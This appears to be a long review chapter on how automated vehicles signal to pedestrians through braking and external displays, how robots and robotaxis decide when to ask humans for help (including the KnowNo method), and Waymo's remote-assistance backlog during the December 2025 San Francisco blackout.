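*Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) reviews earlier experiments on braking. In one, by Dietrich and others, pedestrians started to cross significantly earlier when an automated vehicle braked defensively. In another, by Ackermann and others, people recognised hard braking faster than gentle braking. These findings favour different braking styles, but starting early probably matters more. A car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking 5.8 seconds before it stops if it slows at 2.4 metres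 per second squared, but only 2.8 seconds before if it slows at 5. A pedestrian would have to recognise the harder braking 3 seconds faster to know equally early that the car was stopping.

Stopping short of a pedestrian also helps. Lau and colleagues describe a test by Dey and others in which a real car started braking 45 metres from the pedestrian, slowed at 2.4 metres per second squared and stopped 5 metres before her. Stopping short changes how long the car would take to reach her at its current speed. If the car doesn't brake, this time falls by one second every second. If it brakes steadily to a stop right in front of her, the time falls half as fast but keeps falling until the car stops. If it stops 5 metres short, the time falls from 3.2 seconds to 2.0, then starts to rise about 2 seconds before the car stops. This gives her clear evidence that the car is yielding while it is still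 10 metres away.

### Three ways of braking, with and without text

*The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence* (Tian, Luo and Tan, 2025) compared three ways of braking. Its 23 participants, aged 22 to 29, watched videos of a car that was travelling at 50 km/h when 50 metres away and stopped at their imagined position. The car braked gently throughout, braked late and hard, or braked gently at first, stayed fast, and then braked hard at the end. Each version appeared once with a green text display telling the pedestrian to cross and once without. Participants swiped up or down on a tablet as their willingness to cross changed.

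Without the text, people's willingness to cross fell as the car approached and recovered as it stopped. Two seconds before the stop, people were more willing to cross in front of the car that braked gently than the one that began braking gently and finished hard. The average difference was fairly large, at about 0.8 times its standard deviation across participants. A second after the late-braking car had stopped, people were still less willing to cross in front of it than in front of either of the others.

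Participants said in interviews that the car that began braking gently had seemed to be yielding, but then its speed made them doubt it. The text also helped most with this car. Two seconds before the stop, the gain from the text was 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 for the gentle car and 0.5 for the late-braking one. But the text did not make up for poor braking. With the display on, people were still significantly more willing to cross in front of the gentle car during the last two seconds.

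Every car in the study stopped, so greater willingness to cross was always the right response, and participants could have learned this during the study. They only reported what they would do, so the results don't show how much sooner they would have stepped out. The cars also did not stop short, so people never saw the time to arrival start to rise before the stop. A car that stopped 5 metres short might have needed the text less.

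### Size and position

The same braking may be less reassuring from a larger vehicle. In an online experiment by Lau and colleagues, 149 people were significantly more willing to cross in front of a smaller automated vehicle than a larger one. This fits the threshold rule, since being hit by a larger vehicle is likely to be worse and a pedestrian should want to be surer that it will stop. A delivery truck may therefore need to brake earlier than a small car to get the same response.

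A car's sideways position can also affect people's willingness to cross, but its meaning is less clear. A car that moves towards the centre line may be giving a pedestrian more room as it drives past, or steering round something she can't see. Edging forwards or backwards at a junction is easier to interpret. Creeping forwards shows that the car is trying to go next, and backing up slightly, as in the simulator study by Sadigh and colleagues, shows that someone else can go first.

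### When movement says too little or too much

At very low speed, a car's current movement reveals little about what it will do next. A car creeping at half a metre per second towards a pedestrian 3 metres away would take 6 seconds to reach them. If it accelerated at 2 metres per second squared, it would take 1.5 seconds.

A stationary car is even harder to read because it looks much the same whether it is yielding, waiting for the traffic ahead, letting out a passenger or broken down. The pedestrian has to rely on how it stopped and what is around it. A car that braked early and stopped short with an empty road ahead is probably yielding, but someone who looks up only after it has stopped misses most of that evidence.

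Designers can also try to express too much. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) made an automated car brake hesitantly to show that it was unsure about a pedestrian. In the more extreme version, it slowed from 11 metres per second to 2, sped up to 7 and then stopped. Of the 26 people who encountered it in virtual reality, 7 described the movement as uncertainty or hesitation. Others thought the system had made an error or the car had changed its mind.

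Participants felt safer when the car braked steadily and showed its confidence as a percentage on a screen. Both the braking and the display differed in that comparison, so we can't tell how much harm the uneven braking did by itself. But Luo and colleagues cite work by Schmidt and others in which pedestrians often saw unexpected vehicle movements as erratic or even hostile.

de Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, review the argument that movement already tells pedestrians what they need to know, so cars have no need of extra displays and lamps. They set against it the fact that unclear movement contributes to a large share of today's accidents between pedestrians and vehicles. Both points can be true, because the many encounters in which movement works well leave no accident report.

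### Informing and intimidating

A movement can be legible without being courteous. Accelerating towards a crosswalk makes a car's intention very clear and would raise its legibility score. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), simulated pedestrians were more likely to yield when a nearby vehicle kept accelerating. Real pedestrians would have good reason to do the same.

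Timing largely determines whether such a movement informs or intimidates. At 10 metres per second, the car in the earlier braking example needs about 12 metres to stop. If it holds its speed 60 metres from a woman who is still on the pavement, she has 6 seconds to decide to wait, and if she steps out anyway, the car can still stop. If it does the same 8 metres from her when she is already in the road, she has less than a second to react and the car can no longer stop before reaching her.

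A vehicle could also bluff by speeding up to make people wait while being ready to brake if they don't. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) describes a planner meant to let vehicles control what their movement communicates, and such control would make bluffing easier.

Bluffing would eventually make the signal less useful for everyone. If cars speed up as they approach 90% of the time when they won't stop, and only 5% of the time when they will, then seeing a car speed up makes the odds that it won't stop 18 times higher. If half of the cars that would stop bluffed by speeding up, the odds would be only 1.8 times higher. Pedestrians would then have less reason to heed the warning, even from a car that was not going to stop.

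## Lights, symbols and text on automated vehicles

When a car's movement leaves a pedestrian in doubt, an external human-machine interface (eHMI) can show her a light, a symbol or a written message. It can do this before the car begins to brake, or after the car has stopped and there is no movement left to read. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on eHMIs and finds that researchers still disagree about whether cars need them.

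### Kinds of message

Messages from automated vehicles differ in how much has to be true for them to be right.

| Kind of message | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| State | A turquoise lamp, lit while the car drives itself | The automated system is on |
| Perception | "I SEE YOU" | The car has detected the person reading it |
| Intention | A light band that pulses when the car is going to yield | The car will stop, and before it reaches the person reading it |
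| Instruction | "WALK" | Crossing is safe, whatever other vehicles do |
| Warning | A signal to cyclists that a door is about to open | The hazard is real and concerns the person who sees it |

Lights are the most common way to convey these messages, with 163 publications in the review by Tran and colleagues, followed by screens with 153. Animated eyes and faces, sounds, and images projected onto the road each have fewer than 50. A light band needs no translation, but people have to learn what it means, and some have mistaken one for a sensor. Text is immediately clear to anyone who knows the language and is close enough to read it.

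### The difference between "I am stopping" and "walk"

"I am stopping" is a more reliable message than "walk" because the car controls whether it stops, but not whether other vehicles cross the pedestrian's path. Suppose a taxi that signals a stop does stop 999 times in 1,000, but in 5% of these encounters a car in the next lane drives through. "I am stopping" is then true 99.9% of the time, while "walk" is safe advice only about 95% of the time.

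A company can reasonably take responsibility for the first message. With the second, the company invites the pedestrian to rely on the taxi's judgement of traffic it cannot control. de Winter and Dodou report that human-factors experts and international guidance advise against instructions for reasons like this. They also give the counterargument that pedestrian traffic lights instruct people all the time. But a traffic light also shows red to the other lanes, which a taxi can't do.

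*Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2023) describes a study by Eisma and others in which people found instructions like "Walk" clearer than messages about the vehicle like "Braking", and responded to them faster. For *How should external human-machine interfaces behave?* (2021), Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,434 people. They varied the display's colour, position and message, and the distance at which it came on. The message was WALK, DON'T WALK, WILL STOP, WON'T STOP or a plain light bar. They concluded that people read messages from their own point of view. They also found the windscreen a poor place for a display, and warned that designers may have to avoid cyan, which many recommend as a neutral colour. Other studies suggest one reason is that people can confuse some shades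 of cyan with green.

People tend to read messages from their own point of view, which makes some short ones dangerous. "GO" might mean that the car is about to go or that the pedestrian should, and people in experiments have confused the two. Arrows and red lamps have caused the same confusion. The wording is far from settled. Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter drew on earlier research to create 227 text displays, which they tested on 1,438 people.

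A vehicle can also use an instruction to claim priority. If a woman has right of way at a crosswalk, a car that shows DON'T WALK and keeps coming is bullying her.

### Do displays help people cross sooner?

*External human-machine interfaces on automated vehicles* (de Clercq, Dietrich and colleagues, 2019) reports an early headset study in which 28 people held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. The car had either no display or one of four: front brake lights, a moving light strip, a smile or the word WALK. When the car was going to yield, people felt safe to cross more of the time with any of the four displays than with none. Only the text seemed to need no learning.

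The car always began to brake 35 metres away, but the display changed at 50, 35 or 20 metres. The gain was largest when the display changed at 50 metres, before the car began to brake. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 15 metres in about a second, so a display can give people about a second more notice than the car's movement can.

According to the study's summary, the displays made crossing more efficient but did not discourage anyone from crossing at the wrong moment. They also did not change how safe people felt when the car was not going to stop. De Winter and Dodou, however, describe the same experiment as showing that displays also made people feel less safe when crossing was unsafe.

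*Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a newer study, did find such an effect. In it, 41 people in headsets each judged 144 approaches, pressing a button if they would cross between a human-driven car and the automated car behind it. A steady cyan light meant that the automated car would yield, and a flashing one meant that it would not. People crossed sooner when the light signalled yielding, and less often when it signalled that the car would not yield. They did not report feeling safer, and the light made no significant difference to the small number of virtual collisions. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with different colours and a room-sized simulator, people had crossed more often when the display signalled that the car would not stop, so a badly designed warning can evidently encourage people to cross.

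The warning light came on when the car was 35 metres away, which gave people 3.6 seconds of warning at 35 km/h but only 2.5 seconds at 50 km/h. When the cars were 3 seconds apart, the light changed people's decisions at 35 and 40 km/h. At higher speeds, the gap opened before the light came on, and the light made almost no difference.

### Displays that respond to the pedestrian

A display could instead come on only when the encounter needs it. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, used 275 recorded encounters to train software that estimates how strongly the pedestrian and the car are each heading towards going first. It expresses these as two numbers between 0 and 1, s_p for the pedestrian and s_v for the car, and combines them:

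cooperation score = s_v × (1 − s_p) + s_p × (1 − s_v)

If the two numbers were independent probabilities of going first, the score would be the chance that either the pedestrian or the car goes, but not both. With the pedestrian at 0.95 and the car at 0.05, the score is just over 0.9, the two agree on who goes first, and the display stays dark. If both are at 0.1, each is inclined to wait, so the score falls to 0.18 and the display comes on to prevent a deadlock.

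Sun and colleagues tested this on 32 people in headsets. The table gives the averages for a car that yielded.

| | No display | Display at a fixed 25 metres | Adaptive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first looking at the car to crossing | 6.9 seconds | 5.4 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Time spent looking at the car | 5.8 seconds | 5.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| Attention to surrounding traffic, self-rated out of 10 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

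The adaptive display came on in all of these trials, so its advantage must have come from better timing. When the car did not yield, the display came on in only 17 of 32 trials, because people could usually tell this from the car's movement.

Both displays read WALK or DON'T WALK, although a human-driven car was approaching in the far lane. The software assessed only the encounter between the pedestrian and its own car, so it could correctly judge whether the two agreed and still show WALK when another car was coming.

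### When the signal is wrong

People who have learned to rely on a display may follow it even when the car's movement contradicts it. De Winter and Dodou describe an experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues in which people in a virtual street encountered automated cars with a light strip that signalled when they were stopping. At the 19th encounter, the strip lit up but the car kept going. Many participants stepped into the road, and some collided with the car.

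Even 18 correct signals in a row are weak evidence that a display is reliable. A signal that fails 5% of the time still has a 40% chance of working 18 times in a row. A pedestrian can't learn about a rare fault from experience until it happens to her, so the company has to find it first.

After such a failure, people do not simply go back to watching the car. *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024) found that people's reported trust fell sharply after a car failed to yield and took some time to recover, but they were soon crossing much as before.

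The same study compared a light that signalled the car's intention with one that signalled only its state. When a car slowed down with the state light on, people repeatedly assumed it would yield to them. A car may also slow for a bend or a speed bump, so an accurate light can still mislead. *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (Eisele, 2025), a dissertation based on five experiments, found more broadly that the surrounding situation strongly affects how people understand a display, and that people misread displays that don't match their expectations.

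### A message meant for somebody else

A true message can also be dangerous when someone it isn't meant for reads it. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes gently, at 2.4 metres per second squared, to stop for a woman at a crosswalk. Its light correctly signals that it is stopping. A man standing 20 metres nearer to the car sees the same light, but the car will still be travelling at about 35 km/h when it passes him.

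This was the most common concern in the 2023 review by Tran and colleagues, appearing in 30 of its 54 papers. In a virtual-reality study by Dey and others, displays that did not show whom they were addressing made people more willing to cross even when the message was for another pedestrian. Hübner and others had an automated car signal to a pedestrian and a driver at the same time. When it gave way to one of them, most people in the other role felt the signal was for them. In a study by Hensch and others, by contrast, most people noticed a car's light but did not think it was meant for them, even though nobody else was around.

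The car could also show where it will stop, for instance by projecting a line onto the road. The man in the example would then see that the line was beyond him. Directional lamps are another possibility, but two people standing side by side would still see the same light.

### Several vehicles at once

On a road with two lanes, a pedestrian can draw the wrong conclusion even when each car signals correctly about its own lane. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024) tested a possible remedy in which the cars share information and one signals for all. When the nearest car stopped, it projected a red crosswalk onto the road if the second lane was still dangerous, and a green one once both lanes were safe. In the comparison condition, each car projected its own green crosswalk as soon as it stopped, regardless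 of whether the other lane was safe.

In virtual reality, 32 people each attempted nine crossings, three with no displays, three with separate displays and three with connected ones.

| | Collisions in 96 trials | Average time before starting to cross |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 7 | 12.8 seconds |
| Separate displays | 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Connected displays | 12 | 12.2 seconds |

The differences in collisions could easily be due to chance, so the study does not show that the displays were dangerous. But people felt significantly safer with either kind of display, and there is no sign that they were. All 29 collisions happened in the second lane. (The simulated cars did not brake in an emergency, so that any mistake would show up as a collision.)

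In interviews, participants blamed 13 of the collisions on misjudging distance or time, partly because of the headset. Another 10 happened because they assumed vehicles, especially automated ones, would stop or slow down for them. Only three came from misreading a display, each time because someone took one car's green crosswalk to mean the whole street was safe.

The red crosswalk was meant to signal that people could cross but should take care. Some people refused to cross at all, while others saw a crosswalk and a stopped car and crossed as usual. The researchers had explained the system in advance to half the participants, and more people in this group understood that red meant caution. The group still had 13 of the 29 collisions.

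In *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles*, Wilbrink and Oehl (2026) had 40 people in headsets cross a shared space as automated cars came from both sides. People crossed with no display, with a light band on each car that pulsed when the car was yielding, with simulated augmented-reality glasses that drew each car's path and stopping point on the road, or with both the light band and the glasses. When both cars yielded, people started to cross 1.2 seconds sooner with the light band than with no display, and about 2.5 seconds sooner with the glasses.

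The light band also made the decision less mentally demanding, but only when both cars yielded. The simulated glasses helped even when one or both kept going. Each light shows only whether its own car is yielding, so the pedestrian has to combine two signals, which is harder when they differ. On a test track with two real vehicles, people missed the light patterns because they were looking back and forth between the vehicles. The glasses avoid this problem, but few people own them, and a safe crossing can't depend on wearing them.

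### People who cannot see the display

A pedestrian who can't see the light can't tell a car that is waiting silently with its light on from one that is about to drive off. Researchers have rarely studied this problem. Only 11 of the 620 publications in the 2026 review by Tran and colleagues focus on differences in mobility, senses or cognition, and many experiments exclude people with such differences. The study of connected displays accepted only people with normal or corrected vision and excluded anyone who was colour-blind, although the displays conveyed their main message through the difference between red and green.

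Sound is the obvious alternative to visual signals. Colley and others designed a spoken message for people with impaired vision. One car takes account of the others before announcing that it is stopping and that the person can cross. When two cars played separate messages, some participants heard only one message or an echo. Street noise could also drown out a message, and vibrating phones help only people who carry one with the right software.

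Similar problems arose in the mid-twentieth century, when engineers first proposed adding sounds to traffic lights at pedestrian crossings. Major organisations of blind people in the United States disagreed about whether the sounds were necessary, and critics worried that poorly designed ones would make crossing more dangerous. The debate gradually shifted to where the sounds were useful and what form they should take. For automated cars, it is safest to assume that some people at every crossing will receive no signal.

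### People who stop watching the traffic

An accurate display may still draw attention away from other vehicles. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the display that came on at 25 metres reduced people's self-rated attention to surrounding traffic from 7.3 to 6.3 out of 10 when the car yielded, and from 7.1 to 6.0 when it did not.

Their movements also suggested that displaying a message about the automated car left them with less time to spare in front of the human-driven car in the far lane. In the trials where the automated car did not yield, Sun and colleagues measured how far apart in time the pedestrian and the human-driven car were due to reach the point where their paths crossed. The middle half of these margins ran from about 2 to 5 seconds without a display, 1.4 to 3.8 seconds with the fixed-distance display, and 1.7 to 4.5 seconds with the adaptive one.

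Displays on some cars can affect how people treat cars without them. In the video experiment reported in *Equipping Vehicles with Novel eHMIs Potentially Changes How Pedestrians Interact with Vehicles*, people's willingness to cross in front of ordinary cars depended on how many of the other cars had a front brake light. Their willingness rose or fell depending on how far away the car was.

Bayes' rule suggests one reason. Suppose that a car is equally likely to yield or not, that 80% of yielding cars show a light, and that cars that won't yield never do. If a pedestrian sees no light, the chance that the car will yield drops from 50% to about 17%. If only 10% of yielding cars had lights, it would drop only to about 47%. So when lights are common, a pedestrian may keep waiting for one even though a human driver, whose car has no such light, has slowed down to let her cross.

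### From headsets to streets

Most of these results come from people who knew what the display meant and were watching for it. Participants in the cyan-light study received a detailed explanation of each signal, and Wilbrink and Oehl showed video demonstrations and ran practice trials. On a street, many people would see the display for the first time while also looking at other traffic, talking or checking a phone.

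Some studies have tested these displays with a hidden driver, who operates a car that appears to drive itself. De Winter and Dodou describe one by Shutko and others in real traffic, where pedestrians looked at the car no more often when it had a display than when it had none. Cefkin and others tested a light strip in a busy urban area that showed what an automated vehicle was going to do. The people they interviewed afterwards had not noticed it.

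*External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (Rouchitsas and Alm, 2019) reviews two more tests on passers-by, with opposite results. In a car park, people could not work out what a light display on the roof meant and only partly trusted it. Most felt safer with a human-driven car, whether or not the automated one had its display on. At a crosswalk without signals, another team used cardboard signs that read "Please go" in green or "Stop" in red, with familiar symbols and traffic-light sounds. People were more confident about crossing when the car signalled them to go and more hesitant when it signalled them to stop.

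These studies are too few and too different to compare exactly, but the pattern makes sense. People without instruction can use words and symbols they already know, while an abstract light has to become familiar first. Such lights can become familiar with use. Monzel and others fitted front brake lights to 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months. The 197 staff they questioned reported good experiences with the lights more often than bad ones. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), good experiences averaged 3.4 and bad ones 2.0. But airport staff meet the same vehicles every day, unlike most people crossing a street.

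Headset studies are therefore good evidence of how people interpret a display they have noticed and understood, and of mistakes that would be too dangerous to stage on a road, but not of how much time the display would save in a city. If only a third of pedestrians used the light band, the 1.2 seconds saved in Wilbrink and Oehl's study would shrink to an average of 0.4 seconds.

### Are displays necessary?

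De Winter and Dodou set out three arguments against displays and five in favour. The first argument against is that movement already tells pedestrians enough. Later studies confirm that movement matters a great deal. Eisele found that speed and distance remain crucial even when a display influences people's decisions. In the cyan-light study, 19 of the 41 participants named speed as the most important factor in deciding whether to cross, and only five mentioned the display. But the same studies found that displays changed when people crossed, so the importance of movement doesn't show that displays add nothing.

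The second argument, that designers cannot agree on colours, wording or almost anything else, has become weaker. The 2026 review found growing agreement on simple visual signals that clarify what the car intends to do without giving instructions. The experiments with several vehicles and with false signals have strengthened the third argument, that displays distract people, confuse them and encourage too much reliance.

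The best argument for displays is that they let a car reveal its plans before it acts on them. Human drivers have few ways to do this, so de Winter and Dodou call it "superhuman performance". The newer headset studies confirm that people cross sooner with displays, although the cyan light made no difference while the car was more than 30 metres away. Another argument is that displays can convey things that movement cannot, such as whether the car has detected someone. Epke and others found that people who gestured to a car could stop gesturing sooner if it replied "I SEE YOU".

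Pedestrians' preference for displays is a much weaker argument for having them. In the study by de Clercq and colleagues, 23 of the 28 participants ranked having no display last. But most of the people who overlooked Cefkin's light strip said they liked the idea, so liking a display is not evidence that people use it.

De Winter and Dodou also argue that displays could replace eye contact, which seems to conflict with AlAdawy's finding that pedestrians can rarely see where a driver is looking. An experiment by Onkhar and others helps reconcile the two. Eye contact had no effect while the car was far away, but it made people more willing to cross when the car was slowing down or waiting. A display would therefore matter most as a substitute for eye contact at short range and low speed, where the car's movement is also hardest to read.

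The last argument is that people misread movement. In 36 of 56 European junction crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, the person had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. A display might have prevented some of these crashes, but de Winter and Dodou point out that a car that reliably detected the person and slowed down would have done so too. Such a car would also protect people who never look at a display.

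On balance, the evidence supports using displays in addition to clear movement, but gives little reason to make safety depend on them. A car should be safe around people who ignore its display. It should show a stopping signal only if it can stop for everyone who might reasonably think the signal is for them.

### What regulators and companies have adopted

As of early 2026, few rules dealt specifically with how automated cars signal to people outside them. In the review by Tran and colleagues, only Singapore had such a law in force. Its 2024 rules require distinctive lighting to show that a vehicle is driving itself. China had drafted a standard for similar lamps, and the engineering body SAE had published a recommended practice. Mercedes-Benz had obtained approval for turquoise lamps. The International Organization for Standardization had issued guidance on visual signals, most recently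 in 2025.

Older lighting rules limit what companies can try. The United States and Canada restrict the colours and flashing patterns of vehicle lamps, and a United Nations regulation requires symbols projected onto the road to be white. The red and green crosswalks in the study of connected displays would violate that regulation.

Robotaxi companies have chosen much simpler signals than researchers have.

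| Company | Signals to people outside |
|---|---|
| Waymo | A roof dome that helps riders find their car (2020), later with symbols for people crossing or getting in and out, and messages to cyclists about opening doors (2023); reversing beeps (2025); a tune that helps riders with poor sight find the car |
| Zoox | Coloured lights and ordinary indicators |
| WeRide | An ordinary horn |
| Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai | Mainly movement, with no widely used display that is publicly documented |

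Several of Waymo's signals help its passengers or warn of a specific hazard, which avoids most of the difficulties of negotiating who goes first. General Motors has patented a much more confrontational system for responding to people who deliberately obstruct a car. It could start with lights and sounds, then reroute the car or notify the authorities.

The lamp that regulators have favoured signals only that a car is driving itself. This signal is easy to standardise and nearly always accurate, but when a car slowed down, people mistook this kind of light for a signal that the car would yield. If automated cars are more cautious than human drivers, the lamp could also help people push in front of them by showing which cars will give way.

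## Stopping to ask a human

A machine that can't tell what to do can stop and ask someone. A household robot might ask the person who gave it an instruction, while a driverless taxi usually asks a staff member in a remote office. Every question takes time, and the answer may come late or be wrong, so the machine needs a rule for when to ask.

### Deciding when to ask

A robot or vehicle can adapt the threshold rule from the kerb to decide when to ask a human. If a question delays a job by 10 seconds and a wrong guess is as bad as losing 200 seconds, the machine should ask whenever it is more than 5% likely to guess wrong. But this requires an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and the language models that turn spoken instructions into robot plans can assign very high confidence to a wrong answer.

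*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that sets the rule for when a robot should ask for help by checking the model's confidence against past cases. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

The language model first lists four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth option saying that none of them is right. The model then treats the options as a multiple-choice question labeled A to E, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score. A single letter is easier to score fairly than a whole sentence, because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

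The software also needs a cut-off. The designers collect past cases in which they know the right action, and note the score that the model gave it each time. For *N* past cases and a permitted failure rate ε (epsilon):

cut-off = the k-th lowest score that a right action received, where k = (N + 1) × ε, rounded down

With 19 past cases and a permitted failure rate of 15%, *k* is 3. If the third-lowest score is 0.20, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.20. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both remain, so the robot asks which one to use. If they score 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains, and the robot goes ahead.

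This procedure, *conformal prediction*, works as long as the new case is the same kind as the old ones. The score of its right action is then equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions around the 19 old scores (below them all, between the lowest two, and so on). Three of those positions are below the cut-off, so the robot discards the right action no more than 15% of the time. This limit holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, but inaccurate scores lower the cut-off, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

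The 15% limit holds on average over the sets of past cases the designers might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a worse cut-off. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a more cautious cut-off, which made them 99% sure of meeting the limit with the set they had. By their formula, a 15% limit means calibrating for about 11%.

### What the guarantee covers

The table gives results from two tests with real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's preferences, with a target of 75%. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The simpler rule keeps the highest-scoring options until their scores add up to a set total, which the researchers chose so that the rule would find the right plan as often as KnowNo.

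| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | – |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | – |

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. In these two tests, the difference was 14 percentage points, or a little under a fifth of the questions. The robots still asked often, and the sorting robot needed help at least once in 92% of its tasks. With a language model biased towards certain letters, the kitchen planner still met its target but asked in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

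The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. The kitchen robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee also assumes that the model has a correct description of what is on the counter and that people answer its questions correctly.

Because the guarantee is an average, it also counts every mistake equally. If one request in ten involves the microwave, a robot could put the metal bowl in it every time and still meet an 85% target. Designers would need a separate, much stricter cut-off for dangerous requests.

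Finally, the cases have to be independent. Even the steps of a single task aren't, because what the robot does at one step affects what it faces at the next. Ren and colleagues solved this by treating the whole task as one case and giving it the lowest score that the right action got at any step. Their method doesn't deal with many robots becoming unsure at once for the same reason, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

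### Remote assistance and the blackout

A Waymo car sends a question to remote staff, a person replies, and the car can accept or reject the advice. The staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars, which is enough only if few cars need help at once.

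On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes also asked remote staff to confirm that it could go, and waited until somebody replied. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

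Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back to its depot because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and staff fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or bringing them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

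Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition, an average of nearly two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, in many cases presumably after staff had answered its request for help. People had to retrieve the other cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, both confuse stops with cars when they describe more than 1,500 stuck robotaxis.

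Waymo warns that the count is a poor measure of its effect on traffic, because not all of the stops were at dark signals. Some cars were stuck in congestion, behind another stationary vehicle or near people driving erratically, and only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at one of them, the cars would have made fewer than one long stop for every four signals crossed.

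The caveat is reasonable, but the count could also understate the disruption, because a two-minute stop and a 40-minute stop each count once. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

The effect on emergency services is clearer. SFCTA reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers trying to get stuck cars moved called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

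Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called this an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). That fits Waymo's account, in which each car did what its designers intended. As with the delivery robots in Chicago, the trouble came from many machines doing the same sensible thing at once. Here, their requests overwhelmed the people who had to answer them.

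### How a small shortfall becomes a long queue

Suppose staff can answer 12 requests a minute, and cars send 8 a minute on a normal evening but 18 during a blackout. On the normal evening, most cars get a reply almost at once. During the blackout, the backlog grows by 6 requests a minute. After 55 minutes, about how long Waymo took to suspend its service, 330 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 330 ÷ 12 = 27.5 minutes for a reply.

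Modest changes would greatly reduce the backlog. If staff could answer 15 requests a minute, only 165 cars would be waiting after 55 minutes, and the last to join would wait 11 minutes. If a third of the requests were unnecessary and the cars stopped sending them, the backlog would hardly grow.

The example exaggerates the queue, because a car that is already waiting does not send new requests. If 829 cars sent 18 requests a minute when all were moving, the queue would level off at about 276 cars, each waiting about 23 minutes. But a third of the cars would be standing still, many of them at junctions where they hold up other traffic.

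The backlog would also remain after the surge ended. If requests fell back to 8 a minute with 330 cars waiting, staff would need more than 80 minutes to clear it. A car blocking an ambulance would wait behind cars with routine questions unless staff sorted requests by urgency. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a triage system for operational problems.

### Uncertainty shared across a fleet

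Calibrating each car's rule for asking would not have revealed this risk. Imagine 800 cars that each have a 1% chance of asking for help in any minute. If they become unsure for unrelated reasons, about 8 requests arrive in an average minute. Fewer than one minute in 600 would bring 18 or more requests, and the next minute would probably be normal. A blackout raises every car's chance of asking at the same time. If that chance rises to 2.25%, an average of 18 requests arrive every minute until the power returns.

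Cases from ordinary days can show how often one car asks a human for help, but not how often hundreds ask at once. More cases from those days wouldn't fix this. Even 400 cases from a single blackout would be closer to one independent case than to 400, because the same power failure caused them all.

A guarantee like KnowNo's can also hold over a year even if it fails completely for a few days. A fleet could make the wrong choice at every junction for three days, or 0.8% of a year, and still be right more than 99% of the time that year. Waymo's cars may not use KnowNo, but any rule that designers tune on separate cases has this weakness.

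A better approach is for staff to establish once, for the whole fleet, that the power is out in a district, instead of confirming it for each car at each junction. Waymo can now do a version of this by marking an area as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. KQED reports that Waymo also improved its staffing for major incidents but would not say how many people it had added. A state law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to make sure emergency crews could reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

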